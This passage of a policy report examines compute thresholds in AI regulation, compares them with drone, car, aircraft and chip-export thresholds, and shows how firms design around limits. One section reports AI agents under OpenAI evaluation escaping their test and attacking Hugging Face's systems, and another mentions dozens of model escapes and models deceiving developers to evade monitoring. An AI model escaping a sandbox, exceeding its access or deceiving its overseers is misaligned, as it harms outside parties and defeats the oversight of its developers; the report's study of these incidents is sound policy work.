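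If GPQA scores rise with compute as steeply as Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, ordinary scaling would have needed about 40 times as much compute to produce the same improvement. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the tests differ, but the extra operations barely change the total under a law that adds the two kinds of training together.

Epoch AI thinks that lowering the compute threshold from time to time is unlikely to be enough, because better pre-training methods are not the only change. The mix of methods is changing too, and nobody knows how much capability each kind of compute adds. The growth in index scores is consistent with this. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 in February 2025, and OpenAI's reasoning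 model o3 scored 147.1 seven weeks later.

Capability also depends on what happens after training, including changes that add no training compute. Epoch AI points out that o3 does much better with tools such as web search, and that Anthropic made Claude a far stronger programmer by building the Claude Code software around it.

Extra computation per answer doesn't either. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each question, scored between 0.3 and 3.0 points above the standard versions, and the gap grew from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. That is a real difference between models with roughly the same training compute, but it is much smaller than the difference reasoning training made.

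Some developers have looked for a measure that tracks capability more closely than compute does. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, the error in a model's predictions of text. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same, so it reflects progress that an operation count misses. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

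### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X on December 4, 2026 that training most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities." Some took considerably less.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

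McCandlish gave no figure for any individual model. According to a follow-up post, the total included reinforcement learning, but the statement did not explain how operations were counted. In the earlier worked example, the same model came to 8.5 × 10^25 operations under the steps SB 53 names and 10.5 × 10^25 under the European Commission's rules. A Claude model just under the threshold by Anthropic's count could be over it by another count.

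Outsiders cannot check the claim either. McCandlish had some reason to be frank, since the statement gave competitors useful information and supported a rule that Anthropic expects to affect it more than most developers. The statement was also good publicity for Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though McCandlish conceded that the company does not know their figures.

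The disclosure also gives reason to be cautious about outside estimates of training compute. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the thread that backslashN started, had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. If informed observers overestimated by a factor of three or more, studies that use such estimates have understated how efficient some developers are.

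Nesov now guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, fall below 10^26, while Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, fall above it. If so, Opus 4.6 used less compute than Grok 3, the first model above the threshold, but scored 16 points higher. At release, Opus 4.6 was 1.2 points behind the best score on the index, and Opus 4.8 was 4 points behind. A threshold of 10^26 would then miss models one to three and a half months behind the frontier.

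The guess also limits what McCandlish could have meant by the frontier. Fable 5, which Nesov places above the threshold, was the only Claude model to set a record on the index in 2026 through early August. The smaller models that pushed the frontier may have done so in particular skills, such as programming, or by Anthropic's own measures.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, described an attack on its systems by AI agents. It wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting." KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the agents had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data.

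The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. The company said a combination of its models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A hearing paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee dates OpenAI's statement to July 21 and cites its title, which places the incident "during model evaluation." The attack came from the developer's own test going wrong, not from a customer misusing the model.

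The incident is evidence that capability matters. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity, and Sol's score on Epoch AI's index was within 1.5 points of the record. A much weaker model could hardly have carried out the same attack. But one incident is not enough to establish how quickly the danger grows with capability, or where to set a threshold.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied solely on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were below the compute threshold.

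The law's definition of an incident offers a simpler explanation. SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident," and it lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
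- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage can qualify as an incident only under the last item, which requires that the model deceived its own developer. Even if the legislature had set the compute threshold at 10^25 or removed it, the Hugging Face attack would probably still have gone unreported. To cover such attacks, the legislature would need to change the definition of an incident.

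In November 2026, California announced a report proposing stronger rules. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), leads with recommendations that include broader incident reporting. None of these concerns the compute threshold. The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

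Dozens of incidents show that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated, but they cannot validate a compute threshold. Anderson and Auffhammer could estimate the danger of vehicle weight because they had records of nonfatal collisions as well as fatal ones. A similar estimate for AI would require the training compute of the models involved, the number of test sessions in which nothing went wrong, and the same information for smaller models. Large developers also run the most demanding tests and probably disclose the most, so a list of known incidents would overrepresent large models even if small ones escaped just as often.

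### Access, safeguards and deployment

The number of operations used to train a model is the same whether the model sits on an isolated computer, runs in a test with a path to the internet, or serves millions of customers. The harm it can do differs enormously. The formula for road deaths has a rough equivalent for agents that break out of tests:

harm per year = hours of running × escapes per hour × harm per escape

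Capability affects the harm done in an escape, and probably the chance of one. Deployment determines how many hours the agents run, and safeguards can reduce both the escape rate and the damage per escape without any change to the model. Suppose a developer runs agents for 100,000 hours a year, one escape occurs every 10,000 hours, and each escape does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If the developer isolates the test network well enough to stop 99 percent of escapes, expected harm falls to $50,000 a year. To get the same reduction by changing only the model, the developer would have to make it much less capable.

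Access matters just as much for deliberate misuse, as the estimates by Anterola and colleagues showed. They rated the developer's own organization the safest setting because they counted only harm from people who misuse a model. The Hugging Face attack happened in that setting, but their estimates don't cover it because the model acted on its own.

Rules that take effect at release can also miss dangerous models. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, but one of the models that helped attack Hugging Face had not been released. Its developer knew more about it than anyone else did.

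### How many models the lines will cover

A fixed threshold will cover more models each year as training budgets grow. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI forecast of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That implies growth of almost 90 percent a year and about 56 models by 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited earlier, forecasts 81 by the end of 2028, so the two forecasts agree that the number will rise but differ on how many models there will be.

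That second forecast had 165 models above 10^25 in 2028, about twice as many as it had above 10^26. Applying the same ratio to Epoch AI's figures gives about 60 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by 2027 and 400 by 2030. The 2027 figure is probably too low, because models had been passing 10^25 for about two years before Grok 3 passed 10^26.

The law's purpose determines how many of those models it covers unnecessarily. Of the models released by August 2, 2026, eight scored within five points of the record on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about four months. OpenAI made five of them and Anthropic made three. If the frontier stays that narrow, most of the 200 models above 10^26 in 2030 will be well behind it, and a law meant for the most advanced models will cover far more models than it should.

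A law meant for dangerous models may need to keep covering a model after better ones are released. A model that could help build a biological weapon in 2027 will still be able to do so in 2030, even when ten better models exist. The forecasts count every model ever released above the compute threshold, including those their developers have withdrawn, so they overstate how many models a regulator would have to track at once.

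McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on the forecasts. If outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute, some models that forecasters count as above 10^26 may be below it. The law would then cover fewer harmless models than expected, but also fewer capable ones.

### Using compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only to pick out models for closer examination. Epoch AI takes a similar view, because it expects the strongest abilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into levels of access, says that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling." It places each system in the highest tier that any criterion indicates, so a low operation count cannot cancel out a worrying test result.

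A filter has to miss few dangerous models and put little burden on the harmless ones it covers. If being near the frontier is a proxy for being dangerous, the eight models near the record allow a rough check on misses. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, a 10^26 threshold missed one or two of the eight, even assuming all five of OpenAI's models were above it. A 10^25 threshold would probably have missed fewer, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could also mean less than 10^25.

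When a compute threshold misses a capable model, the consequences depend on the developer. Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California as long as any of its models is above the threshold, but it would not have to file a transparency report for Opus 4.8 if that model were below it. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. If another developer's best model were just under the threshold and the developer published nothing voluntarily, the public would have no information about the model.

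A compute threshold costs the industry little if the duty it triggers is light. Epoch AI's forecast implies about 57 new models a year above 10^26 between 2027 and 2030. If a short transparency report takes $20,000 of staff time, the industry would spend about $1.1 million a year, less than 1 percent of the assumed cost of a single training run at the threshold. If each model instead needed $2 million of evaluations and audits, the total would be about $113 million a year, and there would be a serious objection if most of that were wasted on harmless models.

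The case for a filter is weakest for rules meant to prevent dangerous models from existing, such as MIRI's proposed treaty. Under such a rule, a missed model may come from a hidden project, and no later test would catch it. backslashN reads Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for such agreements, which assume monitors can watch every computing cluster large enough to matter.

Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a new model of equal ability would still need 10^26. Both the operation count and the threefold gain are guesses. A threefold gain in about a year is close to the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured between 2023 and 2024. If that pace continued for another year, a model of equal ability would need only about 3 × 10^25 operations.

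## How firms design around thresholds

Better algorithms bring AI models under a compute threshold even when their developers aren't trying to avoid regulation. Manufacturers also deliberately change products so that they fall on the side of a threshold with fewer duties. Economists can often measure how much of this goes on because it changes the distribution of products in a market.

### Counting the excess

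Bunching is an unusual concentration of products just on the favorable side of a threshold. If no law mentioned weight, the number of drone models on sale would change gradually with weight. A cluster of models at 249 grams and a gap above 250 suggests that makers reduced the weight of some models to get under the threshold.

To measure the pile-up, economists sort products into narrow bins, estimate how many each bin would have held without the rule, and subtract that from the actual count. Suppose a market has 200 drone models between 200 and 300 grams:

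| Mass | Models expected without a rule | Models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 200–240 g (four bins of 10 g) | 20 in each | 20 in each |
| 240–250 g | 20 | 60 |
| 250–260 g | 20 | 6 |
| 260–270 g | 20 | 8 |
| 270–280 g | 20 | 12 |
| 280–290 g | 20 | 16 |
| 290–300 g | 20 | 18 |

The bin just below the threshold holds three times the expected number of models, an excess of 40, and the five bins above it together hold 40 fewer than expected. If the moved models started in the middle of their bins and now weigh 249 grams, their makers removed 18 grams on average.

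Economists can't observe the middle column, so they estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the bins away from the notch. A careless fit exaggerates the excess. For example, a flat line through every bin except the crowded one would predict 15.6 models per bin, because the thinned-out bins pull it down, and the excess would appear to be 44. The usual correction raises the curve until its total matches the number of models on the market.

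Kleven (2016) explains in a review of the field that the bunching method came from research on taxes. Taxpayers also cluster at kinks, where the tax rate changes but the total bill does not jump. They have a stronger reason to adjust their income at a notch, where the bill does jump.

A cluster of products just below a threshold doesn't by itself prove that makers were responding to the law. Many drones might weigh 249 grams because they use the same battery. The evidence is much stronger when a government changes the threshold and the cluster moves with it.

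### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy rule gives heavier cars an easier target, and the target falls in steps. Under the older of two standards that Ito and Sallee (2014) studied in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometers per liter, and a car at 1,520 had a target of 10.5. Each company had to meet the average target for the cars it sold. The steps determined how strict the rule was, not whether it applied, but they still created notches, with the easier target on the heavier side.

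Ito and Sallee used government records of every version of every new car on sale from 2001 to 2013, sorted by weight into 10-kilogram bins. Their figures for the 1,520-kilogram step imply that the smooth curve predicted about 104 versions from 2001 to 2008, but carmakers sold about 389. The 285 extra versions had each gained an estimated 115 kilograms. The bin at 2,020 kilograms held 8.5 times as many versions as the curve predicted.

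In 2009 a new standard put the steps at different weights, and the bunching shifted to the new steps. A preference for round numbers or a common engine size can't explain that shift. Some of the later bunching may be a response to a subsidy for individual models that the government also introduced in 2009, but the earlier bunching cannot be.

Carmakers made about 10 percent of versions heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. This is probably an underestimate, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up by more than one step.

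They then estimated the cost in lives. The added 110 kilograms is 242 pounds. Anderson and Auffhammer's research on American crashes puts the added chance of a death at 0.09 percentage points per 1,000 pounds, and Ito and Sallee valued a life at $9.3 million:

0.242 × 0.0009 × $9.3 million = about $2,026 per heavier car

Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year. If a tenth of them are heavier, the extra weight costs about $1.0 billion a year, or roughly 109 deaths for each year's new cars.

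That total is less certain than the weight estimate. The 0.09 points is the added chance of a death when two vehicles collide, so applying it to a car's whole life assumes that each car has one such collision. The 10 percent is also a share of versions, not of sales, and the heavier versions may sell better or worse than the rest. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. A rule meant to save fuel led companies to build cars that burn more fuel and do more damage to what they hit.

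Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would not solve the problem. Since 2012, American fuel-economy rules have set gradually lower targets for cars with larger footprints, measured as the area of the rectangle between the tires. Each extra square inch lowers the target slightly, so carmakers have a reason to enlarge cars but no particular size to aim for. A test for bunching might find none even if every car had grown. Ito and Sallee's model supports a single standard for all cars, with companies free to trade credits.

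Even a rounding rule can create a threshold. R&D World describes research by Sallee and Slemrod on American fuel-economy labels, which show whole numbers. A car gets the higher number once it reaches the half-mile-per-gallon mark, and carmakers can gain the last fraction of a mile per gallon by recalibrating the car or selling a lighter version.

### Drones at 249 and 199 grams

DJI launched the 249-gram Mavic Mini, its first drone under 250 grams, in October 2019. Murison (2019) wrote in *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It* that DJI had designed the drone "very deliberately" to fit under the registration limits of the FAA and other authorities.

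Japan's weight limit at the time was 200 grams, and DJI sold a 199-gram version of its Mavic Mini there. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*, a DJI representative confirmed that the company made this version to fit the regulations. It was the same size as the standard version but had a smaller battery and flew for 18 minutes instead of 30.

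This repeats the Japanese car test with a single product. The threshold was 50 grams lower, so the manufacturer made the drone 50 grams lighter, which cut its flying time by 40 percent. The Drone Girl (2019), a drone news site, concluded that safety could not be the only reason for the 249-gram weight.

In most countries, buyers avoided only a small duty, which the product reviewer DC Rainmaker (2019) described as a one-minute registration. In Canada, however, the lower weight also let people fly without taking a test. The weight limits shaped a major product even where the duty was small, perhaps because "no registration needed" helps sell it.

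Was the lighter drone a dodge, or the safety gain that the rule was for? For people on the ground it was a gain. For drones of the same size and shape, the energy on landing rises with the square of the mass. With the 2015 task force's values for drag and area, the results are:

| Mass | Energy on landing |
|---|---|
| 350 g | 163 joules |
| 249 g | 83 joules |
| 199 g | 53 joules |

A maker that trims a 350-gram drone to 249 grams halves the energy with which it can hit someone. Assuming that harm is proportional to energy, the exemption would cancel this safety benefit if it also doubled the number of flights. Nobody has published the flight counts needed to check whether it has.

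For other harms, making the drone lighter mostly avoided the rules without reducing the risk. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2023) pointed out that drones under 250 grams had become far more capable and could enter restricted airspace, fly dangerously close to people and buildings, and record personal data. A camera on a 249-gram drone can invade privacy as easily as one on a 260-gram drone. The drone that damaged a firefighting airplane near Los Angeles in 2025 was a DJI Mini.

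Pilots of the lightest drones also had less reason to learn the rules, because Britain did not require them to take its free online theory test. In a survey for the authority, only 56 percent of drone users knew that the operator of a camera drone under 250 grams had to register, and 21 percent named the 400-foot height limit without prompting. The survey covered drone users in general, so these figures don't show that owners of light drones knew less than others.

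DJI kept protections in the Mini. The launch text, reprinted in iClarified's *DJI Announces Ultra-Light 'Mavic Mini' Drone*, lists software to help pilots avoid restricted areas, a remote identification system, and a built-in height limit. But a company can withdraw features it adds by choice. A regulator worried about airspace would do better to require them on any drone that can fly high and far, whatever it weighs.

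### Aircraft and declared driving levels

A weight limit can work against safety when a person sits inside the product. If an ultralight is already just under the American limit of 254 pounds, a designer who wants a stronger frame or better brakes has to remove weight elsewhere. The rule exempts parachutes, but a sturdier seat counts toward the limit.

The stall-speed limit for light-sport airplanes leads designers in another direction. An airplane's stall speed is:

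V = √(2W ÷ (ρ·S·C))

W is the airplane's weight, ρ the density of air, S the wing area and C the most lift that the wing's shape and flaps can produce. A designer can double the weight and still stall at 61 knots by doubling S × C, with larger wings, better flaps or both. The airplane still lands at the speed the rule allows, but it hits with twice the energy, so the limit does little to protect people on the ground.

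A carmaker may be able to stay below a threshold without changing the hardware. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles cover Levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's scale. A company with a Level 2 system needs no testing permit and does not have to file the yearly reports on how often a person had to take over. In 2020 Tesla told the state's motor vehicle department that its feature for driving on city streets was a Level 2 system. Another company testing equally capable software would need the permit if it intended the software to drive without supervision.

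The declaration has some substance, because at Level 2 the driver is responsible for catching the system's mistakes, and an attentive driver is a real safeguard. That safeguard weakens as the system improves, because people stop watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. The category can therefore become less accurate even if the company's declaration stays the same.

Bunching estimates don't help here because declared automation levels have no smooth distribution to compare with. A regulator has to compare what a feature does on the road with what its maker says about it, or apply the duty to systems on both sides of the threshold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did the latter in 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones.

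### Chips made to fit export limits

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip over the limits needs a license that the government will usually refuse, so chipmakers have a strong incentive to stay under them. Nvidia has designed several products to do so.

The first rule covered chips that crossed both a performance score of 4,800 and a chip-to-chip data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, which performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores around 16,000.

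Nvidia designed chips for China that met US export controls by slowing the links between chips without reducing their processing power. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that the A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 it was based on. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that no one could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later released the H800, which had the same processing power as the H100 but slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

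Slower links matter because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and each chip waits for the others. Engineers can reduce the traffic, though, and the Commerce Department concluded that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains how the department's October 2023 rule responded. It dropped the limit on link speed and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip now needed:

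- a full license at a score of 4,800, or at 1,600 with a density of 5.92;
- an expedited license, if going to China, at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The density threshold let the department regulate weaker data center chips without covering old ones that nobody would use to train a large model. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the rule as a warning that designing chips for China was a waste of effort because "the rules will catch up."

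Nvidia announced three more chips for China the following month. Their scores follow from the speeds that Nvidia quoted for 8-bit numbers:

| Chip | Score | Density | Nearest limit | Margin below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 | 3.5% |

Three chips are too few for a bunching estimate, but with each of them within 4 percent of a limit nobody needs one.

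The H20's score was only about 15 percent of the H100's, apparently a much bigger concession than the A800's slower links. But the H20 could read its memory very fast, and neither limit covered memory speed. The think tank IFP, which argued for a ban, estimated that the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model). Developers had meanwhile begun to use inference to write training data and for reinforcement learning, so the H20 had become useful for building frontier models even though it was poor at ordinary training.

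The government based its next limit on the H20 itself. In April 2025, according to an Nvidia filing, it required a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the same quarter, so the business had been worth the risk. IFP notes that the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months before the 2023 rule stopped it. The license requirement for the H20 came about 17 months after the chip was announced.

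By May 2025 Nvidia was planning another chip, the B30, with a different type of memory. In August the government approved the H20 after all, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. It later allowed sales of the much stronger H200 and collected a 25 percent tariff. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By then the terms of trade with China mattered at least as much as any technical threshold.

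Chinese companies could also get around the limits without a special chip. They rented time on restricted processors in data centers abroad. The US government moved to close this gap in 2026, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes two other methods. The memory maker ChangXin reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 limits. Huawei, which was on a list of restricted companies, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. Honor stayed off the list and resumed buying foreign technology.

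The Honor sale illustrates a risk of regulating AI companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to treat a firm that splits itself up to avoid regulation as a single company, and the American state laws count affiliates' revenue to prevent the same evasion. A real sale to a new owner is harder to address because the two businesses are no longer affiliates.

### Whether AI developers stay below the compute lines

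No developer is known to have kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid legal duties. This is weak evidence that none has, because most developers keep their compute figures secret, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and two of the three state laws have not yet taken effect.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could get around a compute threshold. In their main example, a company has a model just under the threshold and wants a better one. It can train a larger model from scratch and cross the threshold, or it can continue training the old one with additional compute that is itself below the threshold, and hope that the law does not add the two amounts together. The European and California rules both add them together when the same company does all the training.

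Another technique, model expansion, enlarges a trained model and continues training it, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch. At the top of that range, a model that would otherwise take 4.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 10^26. A developer could also train with about a hundredth of the compute and compensate by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer. Few companies with millions of users would choose that, because every question would need the extra compute. It makes more sense for a developer that needs a small number of very good answers.

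Model expansion, better data and better algorithms save money even without a law, so a firm's use of them does not show whether it is trying to avoid a threshold. Firms that are avoiding one tend to give up something customers want. The Japanese Mavic Mini had 12 minutes less flight time, the A800 chip had a third less link speed, and Japanese cars became 110 kilograms heavier. An AI developer would make a similar sacrifice if it stopped a training run early with the chips already booked, or trained a weaker model only for Europe.

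By that standard, Anthropic seems to have trained models below 10^26 operations for efficiency rather than to avoid the threshold. The company recommends a lower threshold, which would probably cover more of its own models. As long as its largest models exceed California's threshold, keeping a smaller model below it saves the company only a short report.

A developer has the strongest incentive to stay under a compute threshold when its best model would only just cross it. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects test scores implies that cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 would lower a score of 51.6 percent to 50, while cutting one from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 would lower a score of 59 percent to 50. A company would hardly notice the smaller loss, and if it had no other frontier model, the cut would free it from every duty under the state laws. The EU's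 threshold matters more because it triggers heavier duties. If developers are avoiding any compute threshold, they are most likely companies well behind the frontier that sell in Europe and keep their runs just under 10^25 operations.

Staying under the $500 million revenue line is much less attractive, because a company would have to turn away customers to avoid writing a risk framework. Smaller firms respond to size thresholds elsewhere. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that livestock farms shrank to stay under a federal limit. However, a study of the Clean Air Act's exemption for small plants found that firms moved to less regulated counties, and did not find that they manipulated their size.

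An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have removed most of the incentive to stay under the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the draft, which also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped this clause. It would have applied whether developers stayed under the threshold to avoid regulation or because their training was more efficient, but it would also have revived the arguments about which tests to trust.

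### Signs a regulator can watch for

The most direct sign that firms are designing around a threshold is a cluster of systems just below it, and a regulator can calculate in advance how large a cluster would be suspicious. Suppose AI models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale near the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, with 60 for each tenfold increase in compute. About six should then fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The probability of 14 or more falling there by chance is about 0.3%.

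Outsiders could not check today whether AI models cluster just below a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. If their estimates are off by a factor of three, a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 would appear scattered between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25, on both sides of the threshold. Drone regulators can check more easily because anyone can buy a drone and weigh it.

Several other signs don't need a large market:

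- A company sells an altered version in one jurisdiction only, as DJI did in Japan and Nvidia did in China.
- The regulated quantity falls while a related one that no rule mentions goes up. The H20's processing score dropped and its memory stayed fast, and light drones gained better cameras.
- A product changes category on paper. The 2023 chip rule treats chips "designed or marketed" for data centers more strictly, so a chipmaker that rewrote a brochure without redesigning the chip would deserve a call.
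- A developer publishes a large set of synthetic training text shortly before using it, which takes the compute behind that text out of the Commission's count. There are good scientific reasons to publish data too, so the timing would only justify a question.
- A company sells or spins off the part of its business that would have crossed a threshold.

None of these proves avoidance, and a regulator that treated every product near a threshold as suspect would mostly punish good engineering. With little effort, it can ask how the firm would have built the product if the threshold were somewhere else, and request the design documents or training budget from before the change.

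Detecting a cluster of models just below a threshold requires records from exempt developers. A developer that estimates its compute at 9 × 10^24 operations files nothing with the Commission, so the Commission cannot tell whether many models fall just below its threshold. It could fill this gap by asking every developer above 3 × 10^24 to report its compute estimate, with no other duty attached. That request would give companies a small incentive to stay below 3 × 10^24, but few would redesign a model to avoid sending one number.

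## Revising a threshold

In June 2022, Japan lowered the weight threshold for its drone rules from 200 grams to 100 grams. Owners of the 199-gram Mavic Mini, which DJI had built to fit under the old limit, now had to register it. In 2025, the FAA changed the measure itself, replacing weight with stall speed in its definition of light-sport airplanes.

AI thresholds have a shorter history of revision. Governments have repealed one and cut back another to match one in a different jurisdiction. But by early December 2026, neither the EU nor any of the three American states had updated the compute figure in its law to account for better algorithms.

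### Drones, aircraft and trucks

| Rule | Old line | New line | Who decided | Age of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, drones | 200 g (2015) | 100 g (2022) | Transport ministry, by ordinance | 6.5 years |
| Britain, drone pilots' theory test | 250 g (2019) | 100 g (2026) | Government, after a review by the aviation authority | 6 years |
| US light-sport airplanes | 1,320 lb on land (2004) | Stall speed of 61 knots, four seats (2025) | FAA | 21 years |
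| US small airplanes | Weight and engine type | Passenger seats and speed (2017) | FAA, on orders from Congress | Decades |
| EU drones | 150 kg (2002) | None (2018) | European Parliament and Council | 16 years |
| California, automated vehicles | Barred from 10,001 lb (2014) | Permits for heavy trucks (proposed 2025) | Department of Motor Vehicles | 11 years at the proposal |

Japan's aviation act lets the transport ministry set the exempt weight, so the ministry was able to halve it by ordinance when a new registration system came into force. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority began its review in 2023, and the 100-gram threshold for the theory test took effect on January 1, 2026.

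The original reasoning for the 250-gram threshold did little to justify a lower one in either country. By the American task force's formula, a 100-gram drone lands with about 13 joules, a sixth of the 80 joules the task force was willing to accept, and later crash tests suggested that real drones do less damage than the formula predicts. But very light drones had become far more capable, and the British review covered airspace and privacy concerns as well as falling objects. Both governments kept weight as the proxy and lowered the threshold because drones of the same weight could now do more. AI developers have likewise been getting more capability from the same amount of compute, but far faster.

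The FAA's old light-sport limit had a different fault. A designer at 1,320 pounds, like one at the ultralight limit, could strengthen the frame only by removing weight elsewhere. Raising the limit would have eased the problem, but the FAA decided that weight was the wrong measure and replaced it with stall speed, which is more closely related to how hard an airplane is to land. The agency proposed the change in July 2023 and finalized it two years later.

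The new quantity allows crashes with more energy. An airplane of twice the old maximum weight touching down at 61 knots carries about 3.7 times the kinetic energy of one at the old maximum weight touching down at 45 knots. The FAA accepted this increase in exchange for sturdier airplanes.

The FAA's certification standards for small airplanes used to sort them by weight and engine type, on the assumption that heavier airplanes were more complicated. Light jets and advanced electronics made that assumption unreliable, and in 2013 Congress required the FAA to rewrite the standards by December 2015. The agency published the new rule a year late, and it took effect in August 2017. The rule sorts airplanes by whether they can exceed 250 knots and by number of passengers, in four levels from none or one up to 19. Weight now matters only as an upper limit of 19,000 pounds, above which different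 standards apply.

The EU regulated drones heavier than 150 kilograms and left lighter ones to its member states, so a company with a 20-kilogram drone could face different rules in each country. The European Commission proposed ending the split in December 2015, and Parliament and the Council agreed in July 2018. Common rules for operators began to apply only at the end of 2020, more than two years after the threshold was removed from the law.

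California's truck rule is the simplest case. Banning automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more made sense when nobody was ready to test one. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed letting heavy trucks into its permit system, so weight would determine which conditions apply to a truck instead of barring it.

Changing a threshold's number is easier than changing the quantity it measures, especially where the statute lets an agency set the number. But a new number helps only if the quantity still tracks the harm. Raising the weight limit for light-sport airplanes would have left designers with the same trade-off at a weight a few hundred pounds higher.

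### Three years of drift

How often does a compute line need this kind of attention? Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it has fallen by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so:

10^26 ÷ 27 = 3.7 × 10^24

A developer in late 2026 could then match a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in late 2023 by using 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. A 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations would be as capable as a 2023 model trained with 2.7 × 10^27.

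Threefold a year is close to the most recent measurement cited so far. If the 7.5-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found on a broad exam took 21 months, the yearly factor is about 3.2. Other estimates differ. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

| Rate | Gain per year | What 10^26 in 2023 equals three years later |
|---|---|---|
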